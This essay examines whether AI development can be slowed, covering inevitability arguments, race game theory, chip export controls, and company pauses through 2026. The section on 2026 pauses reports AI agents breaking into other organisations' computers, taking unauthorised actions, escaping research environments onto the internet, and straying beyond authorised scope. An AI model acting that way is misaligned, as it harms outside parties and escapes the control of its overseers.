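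Whether the delays were worth it depends on what each side counts. Scholl argues that the supersonic ban stifled American innovation by outlawing the small jets that could have come first. American Heritage says America's mistakes in the race to build a large supersonic airliner saved the country from a commercial disaster. Both could be right, since they discuss different aircraft.

The stakes are much higher for nuclear power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's exit was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air. Supporters of the exit point to the risk of a disaster and to waste that will stay dangerous for many thousands of years. On the evidence so far, coal has killed far more people than reactors have, so closing reactors before coal plants looks like a mistake. But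 not every country should necessarily have built more reactors, because some could have cut pollution more cheaply in other ways.

Activists and regulators slowed the arrival of golden rice, a modified crop that contains a source of vitamin A. The first version also contained too little of the nutrient to be much use, and breeders needed years to improve it. Supporters of modified crops blame the delay for blindness and death among poor children. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but a court withdrew the approval in 2024. Opponents can point to weeds that have evolved to survive the weedkillers used with modified crops, but their warnings about health have less support. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that eating these crops was riskier than eating ordinary ones. It also found little sign that they had made yields grow faster across the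 country.

The ozone treaty has by far the best record. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. The gases already in the air will take that long to clear, so each year of delay in the ban would have pushed those dates back.

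## The inevitability argument in debates over AI

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an article in *Wired* magazine called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics could endanger the human species, because their products might copy themselves. He proposed relinquishing the most dangerous lines of research, which meant giving up far more than the one family of chemicals covered by the ozone treaty. He also worried about robots more intelligent than people, so the article was an early call to stop what is now frontier AI.

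### Kurzweil's reply to Joy

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that October. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agrees with Joy about the dangers and says he helped bring them to Joy's attention. But he thinks nobody can give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, for four reasons:

- Nanotechnology is not a single project. Many separate teams are making machines smaller for their own purposes, and their work leads there anyway.
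- Useful and dangerous research depend on each other. Kurzweil quotes an unnamed observer on how much medicine owes to chemistry, physics and computing, then reveals that the observer is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology.
- Whoever stops will lose to competitors, so relinquishment would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".
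- A ban would push the research underground and leave it to less responsible people, such as terrorists.

Stopping is economic suicide only if competitors carry on, which an agreement would try to prevent. The warning about terrorists is also less convincing for work that needs a large factory or a rich sponsor. The Soviet germ-weapons programme, for example, thrived in secret because a superpower paid for it.

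Kurzweil does accept what he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supports a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything that can copy itself in the natural environment. He also likes a design in which each tiny machine must fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. The design resembles the weakened bacteria that biologists used in the 1970s. As Kurzweil acknowledges, he and Joy were arguing about how much to give up.

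In his later *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, preserved by The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil says that stopping these technologies is not feasible "without adopting a totalitarian system". This is a claim about what stopping them would require. He adds that broad bans would hurt the defenders most, since people can control computer viruses only because so many responsible programmers understand them. This is a serious objection to banning knowledge, but it assumes that the defence can keep up, and an infected person can't be wiped and restarted like an infected computer.

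### From the pause letter to the Senate

For the next two decades, even people who feared that AI might kill everyone seldom tried to slow it down. Grace noticed in 2022 that they would readily try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed coordination between countries as too ambitious. She suspects they tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited, so they dismiss a temporary halt as no halt at all and a rule that would miss one dangerous project as worthless. She admits this diagnosis may be unfair, but it describes the faulty step in the Cnut argument well.

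In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Two months later the US Senate began a series of hearings on AI.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six of these hearings, held by one subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted short passages into themes, one of which was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, said "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Cory Booker said much the same. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, contrasted releasing AI gradually, so people could get used to it, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, but he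 did not mention the option of not building it.

The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and hardly any law enforcement. Leach treats this as a belief in inevitability, but a shortage of rules is something a senator can help to fix. (Even the Californian gold miners eventually met the law. In 1884 a federal judge stopped them from washing their debris into the rivers, which ended most hydraulic mining there.)

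Leach goes too far when she writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that might slow AI or limit the companies' power. Altman asked for a licensing agency at the first hearing, and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system that September. Leach also suggests that senators picked up the idea of inevitability from the industry. That may be true in general, but Booker had already talked about the genie at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third.

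Her method can show that people said these things, but not how often they said them or whether saying them changed any law. She sorted the passages alone, studied a single subcommittee, and gives examples instead of counts. Her paper refers to 16 participants in one place, but its appendix lists 21. Two of the witnesses, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter calling for a pause, so not all the witnesses thought AI was unstoppable.

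Leach's best point is that the industry's witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and fragile. If nothing can stop it, it's odd to worry that regulation will stifle it. A company could reply that American rules would stifle only American firms while foreign ones carried on. That position is coherent, but it relies on the race argument more than on the claim that the genie is out of the bottle.

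### Canute and AI

Cnut often appears in these debates. In a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces, the novelist Stephen King asks whether he would forbid people to train computers on his stories. "Not even if I could," he answers, and compares himself to King Canute forbidding the tide to come in. He seems to mean the foolish king of the proverb. But he is talking about permission to use his own books, and courts and parliaments can decide who needs it. The comparison is also unnecessary, because he has already said that he wouldn't forbid the training even if he could.

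A columnist in the Law Gazette, a magazine for English and Welsh solicitors, made the comparison in 2025 when writing about people protesting outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The columnist privately hoped that the protesters would succeed, but thought they might look like "King Canute and the waves". The columnist treats Canute as simply powerless and doesn't say whether he knew it. The comparison doesn't fit well with the choices that the columnist then lists as still open, including whether AI companies should need consent to train on copyrighted work and whether machines should be able to give legal advice without insurance or qualifications.

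When Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress to "slow this thing down", Tim Worstall of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, called the request "a bit Canute" in *Bernie Sanders seems to be missing the point here*. Worstall correctly explains that the king was demonstrating his lack of power, though the courtiers in his version are a later addition to Henry of Huntingdon's account. He says Chinese AI models achieve 90 to 95 percent of the output of American ones with much less energy, which is a good reason to doubt that Congress alone could stop AI. He also says that no international agreement could even slow it, but he offers no evidence for that.

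### "The knowledge is public"

Dally gave the clearest version of this argument when he told the Senate that researchers publish their algorithms, that anyone can read them, and that software can be sent across the world at the press of a button.

Some historical cases support the inevitability argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, the fullest recent defence of that argument, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) recall that Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and tried to restrict it, but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

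The comparison with encryption works for only some AI. Anyone with an ordinary computer could run encryption software. Anyone with a suitable machine can likewise run an AI model whose developer has published it, and nobody can recall all the copies. But training a more powerful model than any that exists takes an enormous number of specialised chips. Barnett and his co-authors themselves estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later, so their estimate implies that hardware had held it back.

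Borretti observes in *On Inevitability* that only the United States and China are really in the AI race, and that even all of Europe hardly counts, although Europeans can read the same papers as everyone else. More countries may be able to compete as chips improve and methods get cheaper.

People can also restrict a technology that everyone knows how to make. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) gives the example of smartphones. They seemed a fact of life for about fifteen years, and then American school districts began banning them because of evidence that they harm teenagers. Under the grades used for earlier cases, these bans confine smartphones but don't eliminate them. A similar rule for AI might keep it out of classrooms without affecting what laboratories build.

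### "Rivals will build it"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this argument about as strongly as anyone in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop when the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal. But he wanted to deny them advanced chips, which would give the democracies a lead they could use to develop AI more carefully. He therefore thought governments could slow AI in some places, at least for a few years.

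Eisikovits rejects most claims of inevitability but accepts that this one has force in national security. His objection is that it makes people forget about arms control. Modeling the race as a game helps show when arms control could work.

#### The race as a game

Two countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both build, each gets 1, because they spend a fortune and neither gains an advantage. A country that holds back while its rival builds gets 0. The remaining payoff, for building alone, depends on how dangerous the AI is:

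| Your choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build, if the AI is safe | 4 | 1 |
| Build, if the AI is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

If the AI is safe, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't build, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does. Both countries therefore build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies it as a central assumption of people who favour racing.

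If the danger of losing control makes building the AI alone worse for a country than if both held back, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual building is also stable, because neither country wants to be the only one without the AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

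The more dangerous the technology seems, the less the two sides have to trust each other to hold back. Suppose you think there is a probability *p* that your rival will hold back. Your average payoff is 3*p* if you hold back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, if you build, so holding back is better if *p* is more than one half. If the danger were greater and the payoff from building alone were only 1, *p* would only have to be more than one third.

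These payoffs leave out the harm that an AI that escapes control would also do to the country that held back. Grace's version includes it. Each side starts with ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. A side that builds alone takes the other's ten, unless there is a disaster, in which case everybody loses ten. She finds that if the chance of disaster is 50 percent, each side should do whatever the other does.

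With her numbers, the better choice depends on the chance of disaster, *d*. If the rival holds back, you earn 0 by holding back too and 9 − 20*d* on average by building, so building is worthwhile only if *d* is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, you lose your ten units by holding back, whether or not disaster strikes, while building earns −1 − 10*d* on average. Building is then the smaller loss until *d* reaches 90 percent.

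| Chance of disaster | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the rival does |
| Above 90% | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

The 45 percent is only illustrative, because Grace made up the payoffs. If a disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, which seems more reasonable for human extinction, the lower threshold falls to about 8 percent. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. The same estimate of the danger could therefore make AI an arms race for one government and a trust dilemma for another, depending on how bad each considers the worst outcome.

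The main weakness of the hopeful version is that both sides have to see the danger. If one government thinks the risk is 1 percent, it will build regardless, and a more worried rival that knows this may build as well.

*Against racing to AGI* points out that racing can also make a rival less likely to hold back. A country that races because it expects a race may therefore be helping to start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

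Cooperation is easier to arrange when it requires only trust than when it requires self-sacrifice. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. When the players meet repeatedly, a prisoner's dilemma can become more like a stag hunt, because each can punish the other's cheating later. This may not help if the first country to build a superintelligence wins so completely that the others have no later chance to punish it.

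Grace also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, the opponent puts everything into speed, and your safety work is half as useful to the opponent as to you. Your best choice in the model is to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than improving your own chance of winning. Most people would probably say you should race. The result depends on the numbers she chose, as she says, but it shows that an opponent's decision to race doesn't automatically mean you should race too.

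#### Amodei's second essay

In September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whether or not its competitors agreed.

This looks like a reversal of his January view that even an agreement among all the democracies would fail, though he can still believe that rivals won't stop if one company does. In the new essay he is trying to change what the rivals do. Evaluators inside each company could help by telling outsiders whether it is keeping its promises, which would raise *p* in the game. However, coordination among American companies does not address the worry in his January essay about authoritarian countries, and outside evaluators would be much harder to place in a Chinese laboratory.

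### "The returns are too large"

Russell told the Senate that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and called this "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach calculates that this is about 222 times the value of the American stock market, and notes that Russell didn't explain to the senators how he reached the figure.

Barnett and colleagues base their argument for inevitability on how much there is to gain from AI. They accept that governments nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but say this was easy because people could burn coal or gas instead. They consider the real test to be a technology with no good substitute, such as nuclear weapons. Since AI could in principle do any job, they think a country that refused it would quickly fall far behind.

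Substitutes explain many of the easy successes in stopping earlier technologies, so it is right to ask about them. But nuclear weapons only partly support the inevitability argument. Governments failed to prevent the bomb, though they have so far confined it to nine countries. This supports the claim that somebody will build a decisive technology but counts against the claim that everyone will.

They call human cloning a genuine counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or even centuries to give a country much advantage. That is plausible, but it limits their theory to technologies that bring a quick and overwhelming advantage. They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate even these.

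Grace, who doubts that economic forces are so strong, says that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. This shows that a society can leave something very valuable undeveloped for decades. It is weaker evidence that AI could be stopped, because most of the people dying were too poor to pay much for a vaccine, whereas AI's customers include the richest companies in the world.

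A better reply is to ask who would receive the returns. Borretti argues that a superintelligence might make the economy grow explosively without humans sharing in the growth, or even surviving it. Grace similarly says that an AI that would probably destroy its makers is a useless product, and that no economic force pushes anyone to build it. Both arguments depend on the makers believing they wouldn't benefit, and a company that thinks it can control its AI will still expect to make a fortune, even if it's wrong.

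Eisikovits instead replies that AI had not yet delivered much. He cites a July 2024 report in *The Economist* that found almost no economic impact so far. That report is now more than two years old, and in any case investors were paying for what they expected AI to do later.

### "Technology follows a fixed path"

Barnett and his co-authors compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". People can put barriers in the way, but the water eventually reaches the valley floor. Like Heilbroner, they argue that technologies arrive in an order nobody chose. For example, nobody could build a telescope before there were ground lenses.

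Part of their evidence is multiple discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. British and German engineers each ran a jet engine in 1937. These cases share the weakness of Ogburn's list in that they come from fields where several people were already trying.

The essay also cites the Aztecs, whose ancestors had been cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Yet Aztecs and Europeans both had irrigation, cities with street grids, dyed cotton cloth, tax officials and professional soldiers. The essay concludes that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

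But the differences matter as much as the similarities. The Aztecs had no carts and no iron tools, which people in Europe and Asia had been making for more than 2,500 years. If technology follows a fixed path, a society can be thousands of years behind on it. The Spanish conquest is better evidence for Dafoe's theory that competition spreads technologies, because it shows what can happen to a society without steel when people who have it arrive.

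We also can't infer the speed of development from a fixed order. In a study of AI predictions, Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so maintaining the same rate of progress takes twice the effort after each such period. Forecasts of a slowdown can also be wrong. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis fitted a curve to the growth of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent. Fisher and Severini conclude that people who say AI will certainly transform society soon have a great deal to prove, including that machine intelligence is possible and that progress will stay exponential. Recent advances have strengthened their case, but certainty is still hard to justify.

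Several critics answered the Mechanize essay directly. Luke Drago, who runs another AI company, argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. This would be useful even if nobody could stop AI for good, since it could allow a defence to be developed before the weapon it counters. Kulveit, in a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the essay treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. Humanity might become better at acting together and could then choose how technology develops, but this hope rests on institutions that don't exist yet.

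The essay weakens its own central image of a stream. It says that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it, and it ends by inviting engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". If a few engineers in one company can bring the date forward, other people can presumably push it back. The essay argues against delay because automation would bring great benefits, including cures for diseases and enormous wealth. That may be right, but it is an argument about whether delay is desirable, and someone who expects a disaster can accept the essay's whole theory of technological change and still want to hold automation back.

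### Whether belief makes it true, and whom it serves

Fisher and Severini think if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They trace the idea to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who argued in 1993 that the advantage of having superhuman machines was so great that people would do anything to get them first.

In the race game, belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling only if restraint was possible to begin with. In the trust dilemma, each country builds if it thinks the chance of the other holding back is below 50 percent. Suppose both put that chance at 60 percent and hold back. If speeches claiming that AI is unstoppable lower both estimates to 40 percent, both countries will build, and the speeches will seem to have been right. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speeches make no difference because both countries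 would have built anyway.

The belief that AI is inevitable is useful to some people. Eisikovits points out that AI companies profit from adoption and so benefit if customers think they have no choice. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, says that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the "veneer of inevitability" also suits governments, by giving them an excuse to do nothing. By contrast, the journalist Garrison Lovely treats the AI race as an industry's project that people can end. His book *Obsolete*, reviewed in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), takes seriously the prospect of machines replacing people, and its subtitle includes the phrase "How to Stop It".

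None of this shows that the argument is false, since people can be right about claims that benefit them. King and the Law Gazette's columnist had nothing to gain from AI being unstoppable, and the columnist hoped it wasn't, yet both invoked Canute. When people have an interest in a claim, that is a reason to check it more carefully, and this also applies to critics with books to sell.

How companies spend their money may be more informative than their motives. A company that lobbies against a law evidently expects the law to have some effect. It may expect only to lose business to a rival, with the technology arriving no later. But if it tells legislators that the law would slow the whole field, it contradicts itself by also claiming that nothing will slow it.

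## Attempts to slow AI and what they achieved

Attempts to slow AI since 2019 have included open letters and actions by companies and governments. Most targeted one part of AI, such as the release of a single model, the sale of certain chips or one stage of training. The first of the four questions, what exactly the restraint forbade, is therefore especially important here.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

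In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text for several paragraphs. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. At first OpenAI published only a version with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

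OpenAI withheld a finished model but kept building bigger ones, as did other developers. That August Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large as GPT-2. In the same month two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding GPT-2 therefore delayed access to a model of that quality by about six months.

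The delay in releasing GPT-2 was short, but OpenAI learned from it. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's writing, and the average score rose from 6.07 out of ten for a middle-sized version to 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI also looked for misuse of the smaller versions and found no strong evidence of it. Some critics had called the delay a publicity stunt, and GPT-2 looks harmless now.

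A different kind of restraint lasted longer. When OpenAI finished GPT-3 in 2020, it let people use the model only through its own servers, and it did not release another large language model for download until 2025. The company probably kept doing this in large part because selling access made money.

### Chips as a chokepoint

In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The United States was restraining a rival, since American companies could still buy as many chips as before. But the controls are the largest test so far of whether anyone can limit AI through a chokepoint.

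Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train large models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them, on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells those machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let it sell any to China. The chips also need very fast memory, which comes from two companies in South Korea and one in the United States. A handful of governments can therefore decide who gets the best chips, much as a handful once controlled the equipment for enriching uranium.

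The first rules covered a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data exchange speed and sold China the H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the H100, its best chip at the time. A year later the United States closed this gap by dropping the data exchange condition. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's computing power but faster memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running them.

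The US government has since changed its policy several times. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which is more than six times as powerful, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.

Chinese companies also got round the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Other companies rented computing power in data centres abroad. Chinese factories could not make up the shortfall, at least at first. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

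#### How far the controls slowed Chinese developers

Both sides of the argument over chip export controls cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025. R1 roughly matched a kind of reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier, which suggests that the controls achieved little. But DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 2,048 H800s, chips that the first version of the controls allowed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for him than money.

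We can estimate roughly how much a shortage of chips should cost. Developers of the leading models have used about four times as much computing power each year to train them. So if everything else is equal, a developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power is a year behind, and one with a sixteenth is two years behind:

lag in years = log(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ log(4)

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. That fivefold gap implies a lag of about 14 months. But when Epoch compared the models' capabilities, it found that Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei puts the American lead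 at rarely more than six to twelve months.

Chinese developers may have made up the difference by reading published research, training on the output of American models and using their chips more efficiently. The calculation is also crude, because we can't tell from a country's total stock of chips how many any one company can use to train a single model.

Chinese developers were behind before the chip controls existed, so the controls did not cause the whole lag. OpenAI described GPT-3 in mid-2020, and the first Chinese models of similar size appeared nearly a year later. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months. They may have limited the use of Chinese models more than their quality, since a company also needs chips to serve millions of customers.

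The chokepoint may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet made a working chip.

### The six-month pause of 2023

Nobody carried out the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in an open letter in March 2023. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticized the letter for lacking technical detail. In May, Google said that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. The signatories had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't stop, but no government did.

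No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, but OpenAI's competitors were still catching up, and large models take many months to build. As far as anyone can tell, the letter did not change any model's release date, so the grade is "unaffected". The letter probably did help to interest politicians. The first international summit on AI safety met at Bletchley Park in England that November.

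### Promises to pause

The best-known promise to pause was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they might be and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic would pause if it became able to build a more dangerous model before it could put that model's safeguards in place. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a looser promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

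In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause AI development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether it has to pause now depends on other companies' progress as well as its own safeguards, so the requirement will rarely apply in a close race.

A reasonable case for the change is that a company that stops alone in a close race delays the technology very little. But the companies that most need to stop may be those in the closest race. The old promise may also have restrained Anthropic less than it seemed to, since the company never announced that it had paused training because of it.

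### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools) broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Most of the training they stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Agents often practise with working tools during reinforcement learning, so one that escapes its test environment can do damage before its release.

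| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and signs that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments, and outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Unauthorised actions by its models | Several weeks for the training |
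| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved, with a later version out by late November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks |

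#### OpenAI

Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more selective pause. The company first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely restart. Smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest run was on hold.

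OpenAI claimed that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August (Fortune, 2026). Many of these experiments may have been small, but the figure suggests that the company had moved much of its effort to other work.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra came from the company's largest training run up to then, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A run restarted six days earlier can hardly have contributed much to Astra, so the delay probably affected a later model.

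The September halt was broader. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review but had not checked OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

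The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. By late November, a month or two after the planned date, the company had released its successor, Astra 6.2, as the blogger thezvi mentions in *AI #196*.

#### Anthropic

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training itself. Most of the reinforcement learning had already resumed by then, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), so outsiders learned of the pause when it was nearly over. Both of Anthropic's statements may be true, since a company can drop its riskiest exercises and train on others.

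The next pause was different because Anthropic announced it before it ended and had no incident to explain. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, which means making it behave as its developers intend. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continue, and the company may extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

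Amodei calls these measures experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic has not promised to repeat them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that companies should slow down, but he still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

#### What rivals did meanwhile

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. By the time Astra came out, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3, both of which appear in a comparison that Willison (2026) reproduces. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September halt, Reuters reported, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before the halt ended. Google had released Gemini Neon by late November.

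These releases show that the pauses did not halt the whole industry. They don't prove that rivals exploited the pauses, because the companies had finished most of the work on those models beforehand. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He conceded that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do either.

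### How much time a pause buys

The delay from one company's pause depends on its lead. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for six weeks, the next advance comes six weeks late. If the leader is only one month ahead, a rival gets there first and the advance comes one month late. As long as rivals carry on at the same speed:

delay to the frontier = the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter

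Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The announced pauses all seem to have been shorter than that. Companies may be stopping only for as long as they can without falling behind, or the repairs may simply have taken a few weeks.

The pauses refute the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. OpenAI stopped valuable work twice in about three months and remained one of the leaders. In November it said the September halt had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But market pressure might be very different ten months into a halt, and nobody has tried one that lasts a year, that covers every leading company, or that a company can't end whenever it likes.

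Some of the new safeguards will keep slowing work long after the pauses end. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so with a fixed number of chips the company can do only about 83 percent as much of that work.

Anthropic's other measure is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. This is meant to limit how fast AI can improve itself. The wait will hardly matter while a new generation takes months, but if models began to help build their successors in days, it would limit them to at most 26 generations a year. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year.

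Commercial motives may also have played a part in Anthropic's latest delay. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 percent of that went on serving paid use, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság. The article suggests that slower development could improve profits and please shareholders. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, 11 days before the announcement. But a late model may lose customers to a better one, so the delay could also reduce profits.

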